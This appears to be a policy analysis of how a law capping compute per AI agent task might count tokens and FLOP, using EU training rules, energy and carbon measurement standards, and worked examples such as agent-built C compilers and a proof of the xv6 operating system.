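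The Commission lets providers estimate training compute by any method they judge accurate to within 30%. That is precise enough for training, where thresholds differ by factors of ten. But under a limit of 2e16 FLOP per task, an agent with a reported 1.7e16 could have used anywhere from 1.2e16 to 2.2e16, so it might be over the limit. A hard stop would need a fixed formula that gives the same count every time, even if that count is slightly off.

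### Counting the whole project

A stricter rule would count the developer's whole project, including abandoned experiments, and exclude only resources that were openly available before the project began. Developers could then gain nothing by relabelling part of their work as research.

These rules could give very different totals for the same task. Suppose an agent tries three designs for a program, uses 60,000 tokens on each and keeps the last. If a law ignored discarded branches, as Erben and colleagues do for training, the task's total would be 60,000 tokens. If it counted the whole project, the total would be 180,000, which is over the limit of 100,000. The Commission's approach could give either answer. If the agent generated all three designs and then chose among them, the designs resemble the 100 samples. If a person studied the first two failures and then wrote a new instruction,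 those failures resemble research that only taught people something.

Excluding only what existed before the project started would also stop agents from keeping work out of the count by publishing notes for each other, because the notes were written later. An open model the operator downloaded or a public dataset would still be excluded. But applying the rule requires knowing when a project began and ended. A developer's project usually produces a model with a release date, whereas an agent's work may end in any of the six ways described earlier.

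### When a changed model counts as a new one

Models keep changing after release, so the Commission also had to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the first large pre-training run, and the provider's later versions count as the same model, as Freshfields explains. Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

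A law on tasks could borrow the first half and count anything the same operator adds to a job as part of the same task, no matter how much later it is added. The relay agent from the previous section then couldn't get a new allowance by restarting.

If the one-third rule also reset the token count, a law could forbid a small extension of a task and allow a larger one. Suppose the limit is 100,000 tokens, and one company's agent uses 90,000 to write a program that another company's agent then extends. An extension of 25,000 tokens would count toward the original task and push it over the limit. An extension of 40,000 would be more than a third of the original 90,000, so its count would start from zero and it would be legal. For models, the rule decides which company has duties. A law on tasks could use the rule for the same purpose and still add the tokens together.

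### Electricity per prompt

Measuring energy involves a similar choice of boundary. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, estimated the electricity used for the median text prompt to Gemini Apps, Google's AI assistant, in May 2025. They did this in two ways, with results in watt-hours (Wh):

| | Narrow boundary | Wide boundary |
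|---|---|---|
| AI chips in use | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | Left out | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready | Left out | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overhead | Left out | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The chip figures differ because the narrow method used only the 10% of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt, to imitate a laboratory test. So 0.04 Wh of the gap comes from which data centres Elsworth and colleagues counted, and 0.10 Wh from which equipment they counted. Both methods leave out training, data storage, the user's own device and the network outside Google.

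A "prompt" in this study is close to a request as defined earlier. Elsworth and colleagues included the supporting models that score, rank, classify and route prompts, which a count of the main model's tokens would miss. They also assigned each prompt a share of the idle machines, which a FLOP count would leave out because idle chips perform no operations.

Elsworth and colleagues calculated each model's average energy per prompt over a day or longer, rather than metering individual prompts. They then ranked the models by this average and published, as the median, the average for the model that served the middle prompt. If one model serves 99 prompts at 0.24 Wh each and another serves a single long job at 240 Wh, the published median is 0.24 Wh, although the long job used 91% of the energy. If one model served all 100 prompts, the published median would be 2.6 Wh for the same work.

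They chose a median because a few prompts with high token counts, or on little-used models, distort the mean. That suits a description of typical use, but a per-task limit is meant to find the prompts with high token counts. The division also assumes that prompts run for much less time than the measuring period, so that those still running at either end hardly affect the result. An agent that worked for 11 days, as in the Bun port, would break that assumption.

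### The unit in a carbon standard

The Green Software Foundation, a non-profit consortium that includes technology companies, measures software by its carbon emissions per "functional unit". Under the foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification*, a company first decides which parts of the software to include, then picks the unit that best describes how the application scales.

The version for AI covers training as well as use and allows several units. The Green Software Foundation lists tokens for language models, inferences for classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) and FLOP for training efficiency. For agents, it suggests one execution of a workflow, since that is closer to the job the user wanted done. One of its examples uses a completed task that meets an agreed quality threshold as the unit.

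Those two units for agents account for failure differently. If an agent runs ten times, uses 140,000 tokens each time and produces seven acceptable results, it uses 140,000 tokens per execution but 200,000 per completed task. The second figure includes the tokens used in failed runs, so it better reflects what an acceptable result requires. But a limit per completed task couldn't be applied to an agent that never succeeded, because there would be no completed task to count.

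Letting companies choose the unit does little harm in the carbon standard because the result is a rate. A company could report the ten-subagent job as 840,000 tokens for one workflow or about 76,000 for each of 11 agents, and multiplying either rate by its number of units would give the same total. Under a limit of 100,000 tokens, however, the job would be illegal by the first description and legal by the second, so a legislature would have to fix the unit itself.

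### Payments that count as one transaction

Financial law has a rule for counting separate transactions together. The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation treats transactions as linked when they have the same or similar origin, destination and purpose, or other relevant characteristics, over a specific period. Businesses it covers generally have to check a one-off customer when a single transaction or a set of linked ones reaches €10,000. Someone who buys €12,000 of gold in three €4,000 purchases within a week may therefore face the same check as someone who buys it all at once.

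By analogy, a law could link agent runs that come from the same customer, contribute to the same product and serve the same purpose within, say, a month. The four bookings for the Helsinki trip would then count as one task of 160,000 tokens, even if the software gave each its own task ID. Ten unrelated questions from one person would stay separate, whereas a rolling window would add them together.

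Like other rules that link separate requests, this rule would require the provider to read the prompts and guess their purpose. Erben and colleagues draw on anti-money-laundering law for an easier requirement, that cloud companies identify their largest customers.

Two payments of €5,000 also buy as much as one of €10,000, but two short runs may achieve less than one long run, as work on some of the Erdős problems suggested. Wrongly linking two purchases leads only to an unnecessary check, but the same mistake with two agent runs under a hard stop would end somebody's work.

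### Why tasks are harder to count than models

A training run normally produces one lasting model, and the developer counts it once. The developer plans the run well ahead, and Erben and colleagues think it would usually know one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins that the model will cross the threshold. That leaves time to document its assumptions and discuss them with a regulator. By contrast, the provider in the earlier example could serve 100 million short exchanges in a day, so a regulator could approve its counting method but could hardly review each count.

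A model also remains available for checking after it is trained. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a model's test scores with its declared compute to find models that perform suspiciously well for the amount reported. Many tasks, by contrast, leave only a short answer or a sorted inbox, which doesn't show how much compute was used. If the provider deletes its logs, nobody can reconstruct that amount.

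When a compute count misses a dangerous model, EU regulators can still designate the model on the basis of its capabilities or impact, which makes gaps in the definition of training compute less serious. A law limiting compute per task could similarly let the regulator treat several runs as one task after investigating them. This would come too late to stop the work, but it would make splitting a job riskier for the operator.

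## One project counted under each definition

Early in 2026, 16 of Anthropic's agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The researcher who set them up published the project's token totals, so the same work can be counted under each definition of a task. The compute for one task ranges from 2e11 to 1e26 FLOP.

### How the agents worked

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes running each agent as a short program that started Claude Code with a standing prompt. In the prompt, he told Claude to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work and decide what to do next. When Claude finished a piece, the session ended and the program started a new session in a fresh container, with no memory of the last. The program had no stopping condition, though Claude once ended it by accidentally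 killing its process.

No agent was in charge of the others. An agent claimed a piece of work by naming it in a small file, which it saved in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same piece, the software that stored the code made one of them choose again. Agents also kept notes on progress and failed approaches for agents in later sessions to read.

Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. The project used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, and cost just under $20,000. These figures are rounded and come from an Anthropic employee testing an Anthropic model.

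Anthropic doesn't publish the model's size, so the calculations assume 100 billion active parameters, as in the earlier examples. At 2e11 FLOP per token, 2.14 billion tokens take 4.3e20 FLOP. That averages 2.1e17 FLOP per session, or 3.5e14 FLOP/s over the two weeks, about a third of one H100 chip's peak speed. These figures leave out attention, which could easily double the total with an agent's long contexts.

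### What the bill suggests about caching

Carlini doesn't say whether the 2 billion input tokens include cached tokens. If nearly all of them were cached, the model processed little more than the 140 million tokens it wrote, and the total would be about 2.8e19 FLOP, a fifteenth of the first estimate.

The bill makes this unlikely. Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so the reported tokens would have cost $13,500 without a cache. Suppose cached input cost a tenth of the normal price, as *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) reports for the later Opus 5.5. If all the input had come from the cache, the bill would have been only $4,500. Verdict reported higher prices at launch for prompts over 200,000 tokens, but even if every prompt had been that long, the bill would have reached only $7,250.

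It seems more likely that the 2 billion leaves out cached tokens, which would account for some of the missing $6,500. At 50 cents per million, $6,500 would buy 13 billion cached tokens. The agents would then have read about 107 tokens for each one they wrote, close to the ratio of 113 calculated from Sumner's figures for the Bun port. Long prompts may explain part of the gap instead, so 13 billion could be too high. But if it is right, counting all tokens presented to the model would put the project at 3e21 FLOP, about 100 times the lowest estimate.

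### The same work under eight units

The table uses a limit of 1e19 FLOP, or 50 million tokens on this model. The 2e16 FLOP limit from the smaller examples would be of little use here because the average session uses ten times that much. For output compute, training is assumed to have taken 1e26 FLOP.

| Unit | Average FLOP, no input cached | Average FLOP, nearly all input cached | Over 1e19 FLOP? | Who could observe it |
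|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 2e11 | 2e11 | No | The provider |
| Model call | About 3e15 | About 2e14 | No | The provider |
| Session | 2.1e17 | 1.4e16 | No | Whoever runs the agent software |
| Agent | 2.7e19 | 1.8e18 | Only without caching | Whoever launched the 16 programs |
| Task tree | 2.1e17, 2.7e19 or 4.3e20 | 1.4e16, 1.8e18 or 2.8e19 | Depends on the starting request | Whoever launched the 16 programs |
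| Whole goal | 4.3e20 | 2.8e19 | Yes | Carlini |
| One-day rolling window | 3.1e19 | 2e18 | Only without caching | The provider, for each account |
| Output compute | 1e26 | 1e26 | Yes | The developer |

The average session would fall under any limit between 2.1e17 and 4.3e20 FLOP, but the whole goal would exceed it. Within that range, which spans a factor of 2,000, the choice of unit matters more than the exact limit the statute sets.

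The figure for a model call is an estimate, because Carlini doesn't say how many calls the agents made. *El Agente Gráfico* (2026) describes a Claude Code run that made 154 calls and wrote 139,253 tokens, or about 900 per call. At that rate, the compiler would have taken around 155,000 calls. The estimate could be several times too high or too low without changing the result. Opus 4.6 accepts at most a million tokens and writes at most 128,000, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. A call of that size takes 2.3e17 FLOP, or about 2.3e18 if we include attention and assume the 80-layer design from the caching examples, so no single call could reach the limit.

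Claude largely determined the size of each session, because Carlini used Claude Code's non-interactive mode, in which a session ends when the main agent ends its turn. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* describes four runs in which ending the session this way cut off subagents that were still working.

The result in the agent row depends on what "agent" means. Each of Carlini's 16 agents was a program that ran about 125 sessions and used 2.7e19 FLOP in total, which exceeds the limit. But if an agent's run ends when the model stops, each session was a separate run, and the average session does not exceed the limit.

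Counting by task tree gives three possible totals because it's unclear what the starting request was. The program submitted the prompt again for every session, so a literal reading gives nearly 2,000 small trees. There are 16 trees if the request was Carlini's launch of each program, and one if it was his decision to launch all of them. Parent IDs wouldn't resolve this, because the agents coordinated through shared files and didn't start one another.

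Even when the whole goal counts as one task, it is unclear which work to include. Carlini had given the same project to earlier Claude 4 models, but his totals cover only Opus 4.6. He also planned to have Claude keep improving the compiler after he published the results. Including the earlier or later work would raise the count.

At a steady pace, the project would have passed 1e19 FLOP after just under eight hours, so a hard stop based on the one-day window would have halted it on the first day. The same work spread evenly over 43 days would have stayed within the limit every day.

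Training alone puts output compute over the limit, though under Aguirre's cap of 1e27 FLOP. The whole project adds only about four parts in a million to the training compute.

### Who holds the records

Anthropic could observe almost all of this because it provided the model, made Claude Code and employed Carlini. If an outside customer had run the project, only that customer might know which calls served the same goal, and its records might be incomplete. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* estimates that 2 to 5% of Claude Code's usage comes from calls it doesn't log. That gap is small compared with the effect of the choice of unit, which changes the total by a factor of 2,000.

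Lost records are a bigger problem, because Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. A team discovered this when it tried to add up its own work in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). An investigator who arrived two months after a project like Carlini's would find few of its session records on the customer's machine, unless the customer had saved copies.

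### A supervised project of similar size

That team used Claude to prove mathematically that xv6, a small operating system, works as specified. In the surviving records, Claude processed 174.3 billion input tokens, of which 171.8 billion came from a cache, and produced 235.3 million output tokens. On the 100-billion-parameter model, the uncached input tokens and the output tokens would together take 5.5e20 FLOP, slightly more than for the compiler.

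But the team sent 6,058 prompts, many of them short instructions to finish a particular proof. If every human instruction starts a new task, the average task took 9e16 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the limit. The compiler's agents worked from standing prompts without active human intervention, so under the same rule, most of their work could count as one task or as 16. Either way, the compiler would exceed the limit and the proof would not, though the two projects used similar amounts of computation.

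A limit in dollars would also distinguish the proof from the compiler. The proof cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, while the compiler cost nearly $20,000 at Anthropic's per-token prices. Anthropic changed those prices after launch by dropping the premium for long prompts, according to its *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*.

### Another compiler, where caching decides the result

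*Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different C compiler that agents built in 123 hours for $44. The compiler passed all 220 cases in a common set of C tests and could compile the database program SQLite. The paper doesn't report building the Linux kernel with it, so the two compilers may not be equally capable.

This project is easier to convert into FLOP because the model's size is public. DeepSeek's model card for V4 Flash lists 285 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token, so each token takes 2.6e10 FLOP. The agents processed 4.13 billion input tokens, 97.4% of them cached, and generated 64 million output tokens.

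Counting every token presented to the model gives 1.1e20 FLOP, 11 times the limit, while counting only the new and written tokens gives 4.5e18, less than half the limit. A law that counted the whole goal as one task would therefore also need a rule for counting cached text to determine whether this project was legal.

Unlike Carlini's agents, these delegated work to one another, up to five levels deep, so they formed real task trees. The work had two phases, and the software passed the code from the first to the second automatically, so there were two trees. When all tokens presented are counted, the phases took 2.7e19 and 8.2e19 FLOP, so each exceeds the limit on its own.

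The records for the trees were mostly complete. Of the 1,065 agents the system started, 1,019 left a completed record, and four of those records had no identifiable parent. Huang and colleagues also warn that adding a parent's usage to that of its descendants counts the descendants twice, because the parent's total already includes them.

### A bulk job and an expert question

Suppose an archive tells an agent to summarise 10,000 reports in a day, and the agent starts a subagent with its own session for each report. Each report has 30,000 tokens and each summary has 1,000, the same sizes as in a UT Austin teaching example about automated code review. One summary takes 6.2e15 FLOP, and the whole job takes 6.2e19 FLOP.

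Suppose a trained biologist who intends to make a weapon asks why one step keeps failing. The model processes 1,000 input tokens, then generates 10,000 reasoning tokens and a 500-token answer, which takes 2.3e15 FLOP in total. The biologist already has most of the necessary knowledge and needs only one correct answer.

| Unit | Summaries | Expert question | Which exceeds 1e19 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
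| Model call, session or agent | 6.2e15 for each report | 2.3e15 | Neither |
| Task tree, whole goal or one-day window | 6.2e19 for the job | 2.3e15 | The summaries |
| Output compute | 1e26 | 1e26 | Both |

Counting by task tree, whole goal or one-day window puts the harmless job over the limit but not the dangerous question. Counting output compute puts the question over the limit, but only because it does the same to everything the model writes. With the smaller units, the archive stays under the limit, but so does most or all of the compiler project.

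Changing the limit can't fix this. The question takes less compute than one summary, so if the limit were low enough for the question to exceed it, each of the 10,000 summaries would exceed it too. Raising the limit to 1e20 FLOP would put this archive under the limit and keep the compiler over it, but an archive with 100,000 reports would use 6.2e20 FLOP, more than the compiler uses.

An exemption for independent items would cover the archive, as it would the 10,000 customer emails, but not the compiler, because the agents' changes all went into one program. No exemption would help with the biologist's request. A better model might need less reasoning to find the fault, which would lower the count while making the answer more useful. A provider would be more likely to stop that request by checking its subject.

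### How the units score

The table applies the three tests for a unit. The ratings are judgments based on these projects and the earlier examples.

| Unit | Same work, same count | Practical to count | Predicts capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Good | Good | Poor |
| Model call | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Session | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Agent | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| Task tree | Fair | Fair | Fair |
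| Whole goal | Good | Poor | Fair |
| One-day rolling window | Fair | Good | Poor |
| Output compute | Good | Poor | Fair |

The token's good ratings mean little, because its count is 2e11 FLOP whatever the job is. Among the other units, the more consistent ones are less practical to count. Carlini could have halved the compute in the average session by making his agents stop twice as often. The total for the whole goal would have risen only slightly, because the agents have to work out where the project stands at the start of each session. But software can log when a session starts and stops, while counting the whole goal requires someone to know why Carlini ran the agents.

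The one-day window comes closest to combining the two, but it predicts capability poorly because it adds unrelated work together. If Carlini's account had also handled the archive's reports, the provider would have seen one large total.

Even the whole goal is rated only fair for predicting capability, and the compiler project shows why. When the agents started trying to compile the Linux kernel, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. They used the compute of 16 agents to do the work of roughly one, until Carlini changed the tests so that the agents could work on different bugs. Near the end, new features and fixes often broke parts that already worked, so more compute brought little improvement.

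The choice of model also mattered. According to Carlini, earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large sets of tests but couldn't compile any large real project. He doesn't give token counts for those attempts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model rather than the budget or setup.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* compares budgets more directly. On ProgramBench, a set of programming tasks, Claude Code scored 95.5 on average with subagents and 90.7 without them, at 3.1 times the cost. The extra compute helped, but a regulator who saw only the two compute totals would probably expect a much larger difference in scores.
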